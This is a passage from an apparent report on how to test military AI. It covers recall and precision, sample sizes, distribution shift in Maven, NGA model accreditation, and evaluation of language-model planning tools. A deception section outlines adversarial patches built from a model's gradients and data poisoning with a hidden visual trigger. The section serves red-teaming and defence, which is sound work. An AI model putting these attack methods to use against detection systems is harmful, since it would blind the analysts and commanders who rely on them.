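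Running the test is the simplest step, as long as nobody intervenes. Testers should record exactly which version they ran, use images compressed as much as those the unit receives, and keep the vendor's engineers from adjusting anything. They should also count every image. If the software crashes on a large file that contains three launchers, testers should record three misses rather than exclude the file as a technical fault.

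The government can test a product this way without buying it. Whitworth said that the NGA had signed 53 "bailments" since 2018, which are no-cost agreements to try a company's product before any formal requirement exists. More than a dozen had led to a contract or a research agreement. A bailment takes about two weeks to set up. If the agency has a secret test set ready, it could run the product on that set during the trial.

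### Four counts and what they add up to

Scoring starts with four counts. For the earlier example of 10,000 squares, 100 of them with a launcher, the counts are:

| | Launcher in the square | No launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 95 hits | 495 false alerts |
| No alert | 5 misses | 9,405 correct rejections |

The standard measures combine the counts in different ways.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
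|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (hits + correct rejections) ÷ all squares | 9,500 ÷ 10,000 = 95% |
| Recall | hits ÷ (hits + misses) | 95 ÷ 100 = 95% |
| Precision | hits ÷ (hits + false alerts) | 95 ÷ 590 = 16% |
| False alarm rate | false alerts ÷ (false alerts + correct rejections) | 495 ÷ 9,900 = 5% |

Precision is low because there are 99 times as many empty squares as squares with launchers. If *p* is the share of squares that contain a launcher, *R* the recall and *F* the false alarm rate, then

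precision = *Rp* ÷ (*Rp* + *F*(1 − *p*)).

This software would have a precision of 95 per cent on a test set where half the squares contain launchers. Its precision would fall to 68 per cent with launchers in one square in ten, and to just under 2 per cent with launchers in one in a thousand. Balanced test sets are common, but precision measured on one does not show a commander how many alerts will be wrong in a real search. To reach 90 per cent precision with launchers in one square in a hundred, the vendor would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent without losing any recall.

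The false alarm rate can also mislead, because it depends on the size of the squares. If the tester cuts each square into a hundred smaller ones, the 495 false alerts are spread over nearly a million empty squares, and the rate falls from 5 per cent to about 0.05 per cent, even though the software is the same and the analysts have just as many alerts to check. Counting false alerts per square kilometre avoids the problem. If the original squares were 500 metres across, all 10,000 would cover 2,500 square kilometres, and 495 false alerts would come to 198 per 1,000 square kilometres, about a hundred times the limit in the example contract.

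### When a box counts as a hit

Detection models draw boxes around the objects they find, so the tester needs a rule for deciding when a box is close enough to the labelled one. Testers usually use *intersection over union*, which is the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover together. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not overlap score 0. Many tests count a score of 0.5 or above as a hit.

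That rule penalises small objects much more than large ones. At a resolution of 50 centimetres, a launcher 12 metres long and 3 metres wide is only 24 pixels by 6. If the software draws a box of the right size but one metre off in each direction, the two boxes share 88 pixels and together cover 200. The overlap is therefore 0.44, and the tester records a false alert and a miss. The same error on a ship 200 metres long and 30 metres wide gives an overlap of 0.93. The launcher box is good enough for an analyst who only needs to know where to look, but the one-metre error might matter for a weapon that aims at the centre of the box. The users should choose the overlap rule according to what they will do with the box, and the contract should specify that rule.

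The tester must also count no more than one hit per labelled launcher. Otherwise, software that draws five boxes on one launcher gets credit for five hits. Under this rule, the extra four boxes count as false alerts.

Researchers often combine all this into one number called *mean average precision*. The tester ranks the software's boxes from most to least confident and works down the list, calculating precision each time the software finds another launcher. Suppose there are four launchers, and the software's six boxes are, in order, right, right, wrong, right, wrong and wrong. Precision is 1 at the first correct box, 1 at the second and 0.75 at the third. The software misses the fourth launcher, which counts as 0. The average precision is the mean of these four values, about 0.69, though benchmarks differ slightly in how they smooth the figures. The tester repeats this for each type of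 object and takes the mean across types. Under the stricter convention of COCO, a widely used public image collection, the tester repeats the calculation at ten overlap levels, from 0.5 to 0.95, and averages the results. This usually gives a much lower score than an overlap level of 0.5 alone, so a score cannot be compared with others unless its overlap rule is stated.

Mean average precision helps engineers judge whether one model is generally better than another, but it is a poor measure to give a commander. It averages over every threshold, although the unit will use only one. It also averages over object types. A model that scores 0.92 on cars, 0.90 on trucks, 0.88 on tents and 0.30 on launchers has a mean of 0.75, which looks respectable but would mislead a unit searching for launchers.

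### How many launchers are enough

A company that reports finding all 20 launchers in a demonstration can claim, with 95 per cent confidence, only that its software's recall is at least 86 per cent. If the software's true recall is *R* and the launchers are independent of each other, the chance that it finds all *n* of them is *R*ⁿ. To claim a recall of at least *R* with 95 per cent confidence, testers need enough launchers to bring that chance down to 5 per cent or less, which means *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln *R*. Allowing for a miss or two takes more launchers.

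| Recall to be shown | Launchers needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Finding all 20 launchers in a test therefore does not establish a detection rate of even 90 per cent. Finding 95 out of 100 also falls just short, because a test with five misses would have needed 103 launchers.

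The smallest test, which requires the software to find all 29 launchers, is rarely the best one, because a good product with a true recall of 95 per cent would pass it less than a quarter of the time. The contract example therefore used 300 launchers and allowed 21 misses. Measuring false alerts also takes a large sample. Even if the software raised none, the testers would have to search about 1,500 square kilometres to show that the true rate was below two per 1,000 square kilometres.

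These numbers apply to each claim separately. A buyer who wants proof of 95 per cent recall for four types of launcher, in three terrains, with two sensors has 24 combinations to test. At 59 launchers each, that makes 1,416, which is more than some countries own. The testers can photograph the same launcher in different places and seasons, or accept a weaker standard for less important combinations, but they should say which combinations those are.

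**Repeated frames** are the most common way to make a sample look bigger than it is. Twenty frames from one video of a truck are not twenty trucks. If the software misses it in the first frame because of a net, it will probably miss it in the next nineteen. Statisticians correct for this with the formula

effective sample = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where *n* is the number of frames, *m* the number of frames per vehicle, and ρ the correlation between results on the same vehicle, from 0 (no connection) to 1 (always the same result). With 1,000 frames, 20 per vehicle and a correlation of 0.5, the sample is worth 1,000 ÷ 10.5, or about 95 independent frames.

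If the software is right on 950 of the 1,000 frames, treating the frames as independent gives an accuracy of 95 per cent, plus or minus about 1.4 points. With an effective sample of 95, the margin is about 4.4 points, and the product's true accuracy may be barely above the contract minimum. Ten times as many frames of the same 50 vehicles would raise the effective sample only to about 100, while 1,000 frames spread evenly over 200 vehicles would raise it to about 333. Testers who don't know the correlation can estimate the margin by repeatedly drawing whole vehicles at random from their results and recalculating the score each time.

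With video, testers must also decide what counts as finding a vehicle. If one alert is enough to bring an analyst to the screen, software that detects a truck in half the frames may be as useful as software that detects it in all of them. But an overall detection rate of 50 per cent could also mean that the software detects half the trucks in every frame and misses the rest entirely. Testers should report the share of vehicles the software detected at least once and how long it took to detect them, alongside the share of frames with correct detections.

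### How the NGA accredits vision models

The Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, run by the Pentagon's CDAO, supplies software libraries for analysing how models perform, according to CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness*. The guide also has programmes ask whether their models meet "mission-critical criteria for performance, robustness, and auditability", but the programme office has to supply those criteria. The libraries can calculate recall and its margin of error even for images the vendor has trained on, so the result alone doesn't show how well the model performs on unseen data.

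The NGA went further at the end of August 2024, when it announced a scheme to accredit models, called the Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM). GEOINT, or geospatial intelligence, is intelligence from imagery and location data. Whitworth told reporters that good models mattered because a wrong identification could end in "some sort of an apology on behalf of our nation", according to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024). He hoped the rest of the Pentagon would eventually adopt the same standards.

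At the launch, NGA (2024) explained that its assessors look at how a programme develops and tests its models and how robust those procedures are. The agency did not mention a minimum score or a set of secret government images. A review of this kind can catch most of the errors described above, such as a random split of video frames or labels that the vendor made itself. However, a developer with sound procedures can still produce a mediocre model. If it tested properly and honestly reported 70 per cent recall on launchers, its procedures would deserve approval, but a unit that needed 90 per cent should not buy the model.

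Whitworth announced the first two accreditations in May 2025, almost nine months after the launch. One model belonged to the NGA's Maven programme and the other to a partner in the intelligence community. By then the agency had set criteria for its "model card", a standard document that describes a model. Whitworth promised to keep the process quick and repeatable, unlike the "onerous" security approval for new software.

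The scheme opened to industry on a larger scale in spring 2026. Brett Markham, the agency's deputy director, said in May that the NGA lacked the time and expertise to build the most advanced models from scratch and wanted companies to supply them. Its accreditation campaign for computer-vision models ran until 21 July, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026). SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* describes a 90-day process. Counting back 90 days from the closing date gives a start in late April, so the figure probably refers to the whole campaign, not to the time the agency needs for one model.

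SpaceNews reported that companies with accredited models could have an advantage in competing for contracts, because the government would regard the models as vetted for operational use. The next competitions may come soon. Four days before the campaign closed, the NGA was asking companies for ideas on future analytic technologies, with replies due on 10 August (Camden (2026), in *NGA Seeks Industry Input on Future GEOINT Analytic Technologies*).

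"Vetted for operational use" is a bigger claim than the NGA made in 2024, when it spoke of development and test procedures. A programme office that buys an accredited model should ask which version the NGA assessed, for which sensors and types of target, and who owned the test images. If the vendor owned them, the office still needs its own test. A separate question is whether the NGA is independent enough to judge models for a programme it runs itself.

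### The scores that officials publish

Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that everyone wants a report card on the agency's AI, and that there were some metrics. Nearly all the metrics that officials have made public are about speed. In his 2025 speech, Whitworth said that nothing in targeting was more vital than telling combatants from non-combatants, and then that the best way to measure the year was how quickly the models ran. He said their delay in processing images had improved by 80 per cent since Maven became a programme of record. Markham (2026) gave a figure for detection time in written testimony to a House subcommittee. Commands had reported that the NGA's Maven cut the time to detect an object of interest by as much as 80 per cent "in some cases".

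Neither figure measures whether the detections are correct, since a model can run five times faster and still miss the same launchers. Markham's figure is also the best result users reported, from an unknown number of cases. He told the committee that Maven produces millions of detections, but did not say what share were correct.

The NGA makes one public claim about accuracy. Its website lists improving its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance" among the objectives that Maven has helped commands to achieve. The agency gives no scores, and does not specify how expert or tired the human analysts were or how long they had for each image.

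If analysts and software examined the same held-out images, only the launchers that one found and the other missed could show a difference between them. Suppose the software finds 279 of 300 launchers and the analysts find 270, with 18 found only by the software and 9 only by the analysts. A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in eight even if the two were equally good. To say that its models exceed people, the NGA would need more launchers or a clearer lead. To say that they match people, it would also have to decide in advance how much worse the software could be and still count as equal.

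Publishing recall by type of launcher would help an enemy choose which launchers to hide under which nets, so the NGA has good reason to withhold it. It could still state how many independent vehicles it used in the test, who labelled the images, whether any vendor had seen them and when it fixed the threshold. Those details would be of little use to an enemy, but Congress and the commands could use them to judge whether to trust the secret score.

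## Checking performance in new terrain, weather and deception

A trustworthy score on held-out images still applies only to the conditions in those images. Test sets usually come from the same archive as the training data, so both cover the same places, seasons and cameras. A model trained on drone video of Iraqi desert might find 95 per cent of the vehicles in other video of that desert but miss most vehicles in a Polish forest in January.

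This happens because training teaches a model to separate the labelled objects from everything else in its images, using whatever visual patterns work. In the desert, a dark rectangle on pale ground is a reliable sign of a truck. The held-out desert images contain the same sign, so testing on them cannot reveal that the model depends on it. In a forest, trucks stand out less and shadows also form dark rectangles, so the model misses trucks and raises false alerts.

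*Distribution shift* is a systematic difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it processes in use. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), fielded models are certain to encounter conditions missing from their training data.

*Model drift*, the loss of reliability that GAO warns buyers about, occurs because the world changes around the model, for instance when an enemy modifies its tanks or a unit replaces its cameras. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on Maven in 2026, described it as a loss of accuracy "with usage over time" in the podcast *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), but software does not wear out with use. A detection model that nobody updates gives the same output for the same image in its fifth year as in its first, so a programme office that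 reruns the original test will get the same score and won't find drift.

### Documented drops in performance

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target recogniser. It did well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead. On the new data it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, but it was 90 per cent confident in its answers.

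Simpson found the system's confidence more worrying than its errors. If 100 alerts each have a stated confidence of 90 per cent, a commander will expect about ten to be wrong, but in this case about 75 would have been. Raising the alert threshold may not help, because wrong answers can score as high as right ones. Testers can check for overconfidence by comparing the stated confidence with the share of correct answers separately for each set of conditions.

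The evidence for this episode is thin. It consists of a general's remarks about one experimental program, with no published report or image count. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so nobody outside the test can know which change hurt performance.

The figures for Maven are closer to what commands use, but nearly all of them come from Manson. Kraus (2026) reports in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, that Maven's budget is classified and the programme has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years. Outsiders have little to check Manson's numbers against, and Kraus says officials may sometimes have given Manson a curated view.

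Accounts of Maven's first months differ. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeated a report of about 80 per cent accuracy for people, vehicles and buildings one week into combat trials. Kraus, drawing on the book, writes that more than half of the early detections in Somalia were wrong and that the special operators there disconnected the software at first. Both could be correct, since they may refer to different sites, and a model can have high accuracy but low precision.

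The later drops fit the pattern of distribution shift. The Economist's review of the book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China that detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent in Ukraine in 2022. The models failed in snow, and they were no use for assessing battle damage because they could not tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret. American staff collected new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and pressed companies such as Microsoft and Amazon to retrain their models overnight. Scores began to recover, but Manson said this took time and gave no final figure.

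In a comparison Bloomberg published in 2024, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent in snow, according to the Kyiv Independent. Air Force Times puts the last figure below 30 per cent and applies it to bad weather and poor visibility in general. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* describes the people as analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. None of these accounts gives the number of images or the sensor, or makes clear whether people and software examined the same scenes. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to judge its models partly because it had no baseline for human performance, so the 84 per cent figure warrants as much caution as the 60 per cent figure.

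Long after Maven reached Ukraine, it still made ten false detections for every square kilometre it assessed, according to The Economist's review. That is 5,000 times the limit in the invented contract for missile launchers, which allowed two per 1,000 square kilometres. The comparison is rough, because the review does not give the alert threshold or the kinds of object involved, and analysts may have used the software mostly on crowded battlefields.

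Vendors have since retrained the models, so a score from 2022 or 2024 is poor evidence about the version a command runs today. Officials do not appear to have published any detection rate for Maven from 2025 or 2026, and Air Force Times was still relying on the 2024 figures when it covered the war with Iran in spring 2026. The more recent evidence is only descriptive. Manson said in 2026 that the Maven team had been collecting images of Chinese vessels since 2023 and had shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Even so, "accuracy is not where anyone would want it to be". One problem is that some of the boats carrying the cameras have a single lens, and a drop of sea spray can interrupt the tracking.

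Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at the NGA, takes a more favourable view. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) calls computer vision mature and blames institutions for its slow adoption. She refers to models that outperform people at detection but gives no detection rates. She also writes that targeting models must work across sensors, conditions and time, and that enemies who modify their equipment can quickly make a model obsolete. A buyer who accepts that requirement needs test results covering all of these changes.

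### Covering the operating conditions

Testers begin by listing the factors that could change the result. For the missile-launcher example, they might list three sensors, four kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather or ground cover, day and night, and four degrees of concealment. That makes 384 combinations. With the minimum of 59 launchers for each combination, the test would need 22,656 launchers.

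A common shortcut is to test every pair of conditions together at least once, including snow with each sensor, snow with each terrain, and nets by night. Sixteen well-chosen combinations can cover every pair in this example. This catches failures that depend on one or two conditions but can miss a failure that depends on three, such as one that occurs only with snow in a forest at night. Users should therefore add the combinations they expect to meet most often and those in which an error would do the most harm, such as roads that launchers share with buses. When the system fails in one combination, testers should change one factor at a time to find the cause, which the Air Force test apparently did not do.

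Some combinations will have no real images. Defense One notes that pictures of Chinese and Russian missiles from many angles are much harder to get than pictures of pedestrians, so researchers increasingly generate synthetic images from real ones. Synthetic images help testers find weak spots cheaply, but they are weaker proof of success, because computer-generated snow may lack the feature of real snow that defeats the model. If the vendor trained on images from the same generator, the test has the original problem of using images from the same source as the training data.

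Testers should then report a result for each combination, or cell, because an average can hide a serious failure. Suppose the buyer in the example adds snow to the contract's operating conditions, and the test produces these invented results:

| Launchers found | Clear and dry | Haze | Snow | All weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 388 of 400 (97%) | 95 of 100 (95%) | not tested | 483 of 500 (97%) |
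| Farmland | 291 of 300 (97%) | 95 of 100 (95%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 393 of 420 (94%) |
| Both | 679 of 700 (97%) | 190 of 200 (95%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 876 of 920 (95%) |

The seller can truthfully report recall of 95 per cent. The software also meets the contract's 90 per cent minimum in each terrain, with enough launchers to rule out luck. But it misses about two in three launchers in snow. The snow cell contains only 20 of the 920 launchers, so the difference between finding all of them and finding none would change overall recall by only about two points.

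A unit's recall in the field depends on its own mix of conditions:

recall in use = *w*₁*R*₁ + *w*₂*R*₂ + …

Here *R* is the recall in each cell and *w* is the share of launchers that the unit meets in that cell. A unit on snowy farmland that meets 80 per cent of its launchers in snow and the rest on clear, dry ground would get a recall of 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 97, or about 47 per cent. Any difference from the test result comes from the shares, since the software is the same.

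Software with a true recall of 90 per cent would almost never find only 7 of 20 launchers, so the snow result is strong enough evidence of failure. But 20 launchers are too few to prove a recall of 90 per cent, even if the software finds them all. A sensible office might therefore test about 20 launchers in every cell to find the worst cells, and then use its remaining images on the cells that matter most to users. It should repeat a marginal failure on new images before rejecting the product, because in a test of 16 cells, each with a 5 per cent chance of failing a good product by bad luck, at least one cell would fail more than half the time.

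The report should also list the combinations of conditions that were not tested. Parts of the Gobi get snow, and a commander there should see "not tested" for snowy desert instead of a desert average of 97 per cent. Vendors may object that requiring a minimum score for every combination lets one rare condition rule out a useful product. The buyer can avoid this by approving the software only for the combinations it passed, provided that someone tells the users which ones are excluded.

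### Decoys, nets and altered images

Unlike the weather, an enemy can look for the conditions in which the software fails and create them. Against an enemy who has studied the software, its worst result under any test condition is therefore a better guide than its average across all of them.

Camouflage mainly lowers recall. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they "are all still camouflaged". He was talking about drones, not analysts' software, and gave no test data, but he sells such systems and has little reason to understate what they can do.

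Decoys mainly lower precision. Suppose an area contains 10 real launchers and 40 inflatable ones, and the software finds 9 of the real ones but also raises alerts on 30 decoys. With 90 per cent recall, the software may pass its recall test, but 30 of its 39 alerts are wrong. Testers should place decoys as an enemy would, with tyre tracks and other vehicles nearby, and report separately the share of decoys that trigger an alert. They should also show the same scenes to analysts without the software, because good decoys also fool people.

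An *adversarial patch* is a less familiar disguise, a pattern designed to mislead a detection model. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate how changing each pixel would affect its score for "launcher", then design a pattern that lowers the score below the alert threshold. Printed on a tarpaulin, the pattern might hide a vehicle from the software while leaving it obvious to an analyst. An attacker without a copy can design the pattern against a similar public model, and it may also work on the real one.

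Image resolution limits the attack. The example launcher is only 24 pixels long in a satellite image, so fine patterns blur and only large blocks of colour remain visible. A low-flying drone would capture much more detail, so testers need to repeat the attack for each sensor.

*Data poisoning* happens earlier, when the attacker plants images in the training data. A poisoned model could learn, for example, to ignore any truck with a certain mark on its roof. An ordinary held-out test would not detect this unless some of its trucks had the mark, so the buyer also has to know where the training images came from.

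Nobody knows how well such attacks would work in a war. Researchers have mostly demonstrated them in laboratories, with full control of the data and access to the model's inner workings, according to *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. DARPA calls the operational security risks of battlefield AI "largely unknown" on the page for its Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) programme.

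SABER is meant to build a model red team, a group that attacks a system as an enemy would to find its weaknesses. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes four stages over about two years. After four months of planning, teams spend nine months running exercises against unmanned ground vehicles, then repeat them with drones and write up the tactics that worked. DOT&E is a partner. DARPA took proposals until May 2025, so the work will presumably run into 2027.

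DARPA's plans cover autonomous ground and air systems and do not name any decision-support software, but some of the approach should transfer. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, told SIGNAL Media that testers had concentrated too much on the model, when an enemy could also manipulate the sensors, the data links or the surroundings. His concern applies at least as strongly to the Maven Smart System, because it draws on many data sources.

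A programme office can test for deception without waiting for SABER. Its red team could photograph the same vehicles in the same positions with and without nets, paint or patches, so that any fall in recall comes from the disguise. The team should have a copy of the model, because an enemy may steal one. The vendor should not choose the attacks. If the team fails to fool the software in two weeks, a more skilled team or one with more time might still succeed, so the report should state the time spent and the team's skill. Once the vendor has trained on the red team's disguises, the next test needs new ones.

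### Monitoring after fielding

When the Maven team tried to build a model to hunt submarines, it found that the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft wiped their hard drives after every mission, according to The Economist's review. Without saved mission data, nobody can measure how a fielded model performs or collect the images to improve it.

A useful log records each image or a link to it, with the time, place and sensor. It also records the model version, the alert threshold, every box with its confidence score, and what the analyst did with each alert. Boxes just below the threshold are worth keeping, since they may show targets that the software nearly flagged. The log should also include the date someone last confirmed any other data the system relied on.

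Outdated records can be as dangerous as poor detections. On 28 February 2026 a Tomahawk missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials quoted by Air Force Times. Sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had created the coordinates from old intelligence that did not show the school. The Pentagon had not explained Maven's role, if any, when Air Force Times published its account. A detection model is not the obvious cause, and monitoring only detection models would probably have missed the problem.

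Sending back a log of everything takes more bandwidth than a forward unit usually has. The National Academies warn that commercial monitoring tools are often designed for a constant, fast connection, which most Air Force units would lack in a conflict. Some makers of self-driving cars save data selectively, recording mainly the moments when the software and the driver disagree. A military unit could likewise send back the alerts that analysts rejected and the targets they added by hand, plus a small random sample of everything else.

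It is harder to establish *ground truth*, meaning what was really there. The easiest source is the analysts' own decisions to accept or reject alerts, but these are only as good as the checking behind them. Kraus quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." At that pace, precision calculated from the log would be nearly perfect whether or not the detections were right. Better evidence comes from a later pass by a different sensor, from troops who reach the site, or from images taken after a strike, though a crater may not reveal what stood there before. The unit can also have the software search for the unit's own vehicles, whose positions are already known.

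Rejecting false alerts doesn't show analysts what the software missed, so to estimate recall they have to search some images without seeing any alerts. If they find 45 launchers and the software had found 36 of those, its recall is about 80 per cent. The true figure is probably lower, because the analysts and the software are both likely to have missed the best-hidden launchers. This work takes analysts away from current operations, so a unit at war will tend to skip it unless a commander sets aside time for it.

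Some events should trigger a retest on their own: a new model version, a different sensor, a move to another region, the first snow, or a report that the enemy has changed its vehicles or camouflage. Other triggers depend on the logs. Suppose analysts rejected 10 per cent of alerts during testing. If performance has not changed, they should reject about 20 in a week with 200 alerts, and would reject 33 or more by chance only about once in several years. The unit could ask for a retest at 33.

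The rejection rate has two weaknesses as a warning sign. Like precision, it depends on how many real launchers are present, so the unit should also track false alerts per square kilometre. It also will not rise if the enemy hides its launchers successfully. The software then raises fewer alerts, which the unit can mistake for a drop in enemy activity. Only the searches from scratch, or reports from other sources, will show whether the software is missing launchers.

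While the retest runs, the commander can limit the software to conditions it has passed, return to an earlier version or have analysts search the affected area themselves. If the vendor retrains the model, testers need to test it again in the old conditions as well as the new ones, as the National Academies recommend, because a model that improves in snow may get worse in the desert. The new test also needs vehicles and places that the retraining did not use, so testers could not use other pictures of the tank column on the road to Kyiv.

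Pierson argues that approval processes make drift worse because they freeze a model while the enemy adapts. She wants the authorisation to include retraining, updates and performance monitoring, and she puts fielding ahead of further oversight. She is right about freezing, since a model that nobody may update becomes less useful while its recorded score stays the same. But frequent updates without retests would leave a unit with no valid score. The government can allow frequent updates and still have valid scores if it keeps a labelled set of images for each important cell and tests every update on them.

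The National Academies found in 2023 that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing and sustaining AI, and that it was not prepared to update fielded models continuously. They cited Maven as a capability that the service had added to an already fielded intelligence system, outside the usual acquisition process. They also expect that some forward units will have to retrain and retest models themselves, with poor connections and limited computing power, and will need people with the skills to do it.

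## Testing language models and AI agents that advise commanders

Testers can score a detection model because each box it draws either matches a labelled launcher or doesn't. They have no such answer key for an intelligence assessment or a plan of attack written by a language model, because two good staffs with the same problem will come up with different plans, and both may work. The software may also answer the same question differently each time, and the vendor can replace the model between the test and the operation. If the test questions are public, the model may have learned the answers during training.

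### Grading a plan

Evaluators usually use a rubric in place of an answer key. Experienced officers write a scenario and, before seeing any output, list what a sound plan must contain and which mistakes would make it unusable. Other officers then grade each plan against the list, ideally without knowing whether people or software wrote the plan.

*MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for operational planning, scores plans using rubrics written by experts. It weights errors by severity, and some errors fail the whole plan regardless of its other points. For example, a river-crossing plan that earned 92 points out of 100 would still fail if it sent tanks over a bridge that can't carry them. The benchmark also gives no credit for fluent prose, which matters because language models write polished prose even when they are wrong.

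Tests of language models that advise commanders are recent. According to *MA-Bench*, earlier research on language models in military planning mostly examined their behaviour, such as whether they escalate a simulated crisis, and not their competence. *WARBENCH* (2026) compared nine models on military decisions and found that closed commercial models consistently outperformed open ones, and that the constraints of real deployment made tactical decisions much worse. A command that plans to run a smaller open model on its own computers therefore can't rely on scores from a vendor's best model.

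A scenario stops being a fair test once its solution is public. Vendors train models on large amounts of web text, which may include staff exercises with worked answers, and a model that has been trained on the answer can repeat it without being able to plan. An agent with web access might also find the answer during the test.

To detect leakage, testers can give the model and a group of officers both published scenarios and new ones. Suppose the model scores 88 on the published scenarios and 71 on the new ones, while the officers score 75 and 73. The officers' small drop suggests that the new scenarios are slightly harder, but that explains only about two of the 17 points the model lost. Leakage is the most likely reason for the rest. As with held-out images, the government has to run the new scenarios on its own computers.

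### Repeated runs and new versions

A single run shows only one of the answers the software might give. If the software proposes an unworkable plan 5 per cent of the time, testers need 59 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing such a plan at least once. Setting a model to choose its most likely next word every time doesn't remove the variation between runs in practice, according to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a paper on autonomous agents.

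Repeated runs of the same scenario give less information than runs of new scenarios. By the formula used earlier for video frames, 100 runs spread over ten scenarios are equivalent to only about 18 independent tests if the correlation within a scenario is 0.5. Testers should also report which scenarios the failures occur in. One product might fail every run in two scenarios out of ten, while another fails two runs in ten in every scenario. Both succeed 80 per cent of the time, but a commander can avoid using the first product in the two situations it can't handle, whereas the second could fail in any situation.

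All these results apply only to the version of the model tested. Vendors often sell a model under a general name and change the underlying version, so users may not notice the change. *Plans They Abandon* avoided this problem by using a dated snapshot of each model, and a contract can require the same.

The Pentagon is adding models quickly. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported one such expansion on 31 August. On 1 May, the number of AI vendors authorised on the department's most highly classified networks rose from one to eight. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) points out that evaluation staff and infrastructure did not grow to match. If each vendor released a new model every three months, testers would have a new one to examine about every eleven days.

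The cheapest safeguard after an update is to run the same graded scenarios on the old and new versions and count disqualifying mistakes separately from the average score, because a version that raises the average from 80 to 84 may also make a disqualifying mistake that the old one never made.

### Checking the sources

The software's assessments usually cite reports, which testers can check. A program can confirm that each cited report exists, and an analyst can then read it and judge whether it supports the sentence that cites it. The analyst should also look for reports the software left out, because an assessment can cite ten genuine reports and omit the two that contradict it.

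Good citations do not guarantee good judgement. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) had models forecast how prediction markets, where people bet on future events, would move. Its analysis of 2,130 seven-day forecasts used only "clean" models, presumably because the "contaminated" ones had seen some of the outcomes in training. The models cited the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank that tracks the war in Ukraine, in about half of the forecasts. They got the direction right in 50.9 per cent of those forecasts, no better than a coin toss, and in 61.8 per cent of the others.

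The paper attributes the gap to the think tank's detailed coverage of offensives, which the models used uncritically. The models may also have cited the think tank more often on harder questions, so the comparison can't prove that the source caused the worse forecasts. Still, a tester who scored only the citations would have rated the worse forecasts higher.

### Letting a model do the grading

Expert graders are scarce and slow, so many researchers have one language model grade another's work. These judges are known to give higher scores to answers that appear in certain positions and to answers they wrote themselves. The judge used in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) could not check for itself whether a cited source existed.

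A judge's errors can also change the ranking of products. If *q* is the true share of acceptable plans, *s* the share of acceptable plans that the judge passes and *f* the share of unacceptable plans that it passes, then

reported pass rate = *sq* + *f*(1 − *q*).

Suppose 60 per cent of a product's plans are acceptable, and the judge passes 95 per cent of the good plans and 30 per cent of the bad ones. The reported pass rate is 69 per cent. A rival product has the same share of acceptable plans, but it writes more persuasively, so the judge passes half of its bad plans. Its reported pass rate is 77 per cent, and the eight-point difference is due entirely to writing style.

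Officers can estimate *s* and *f* for each product by grading a sample of its plans themselves. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* checked its judge on 1,500 outputs, each labelled by two researchers. *Plans They Abandon* compared two model-based measurements with hand coding, and one of them failed. A buyer should ask for the results of a comparison with human grading before accepting any model-graded score.

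### Comparing software with human staffs

The most persuasive test gives people and software the same problem. The US Air Force ran three experiments of this kind in 2025 under the name DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Planners proposed courses of action for simulated missions, and so did software from several companies. It is unclear how many of the tools used language models.

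In the second experiment, people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Major General Robert Claude said that not all of the software's plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as not choosing the right sensor for the weather. Days earlier, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* had described the software's accuracy as on par with human performance. Both statements could be true if people made mistakes at a similar rate.

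Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. Only 70 per cent of one tool's recommendations were valid, although a single change to the algorithm would have raised that above 90 per cent. If a staff received 300 options and 70 per cent were valid, 90 would be unusable, and the staff would have no easy way to tell which.

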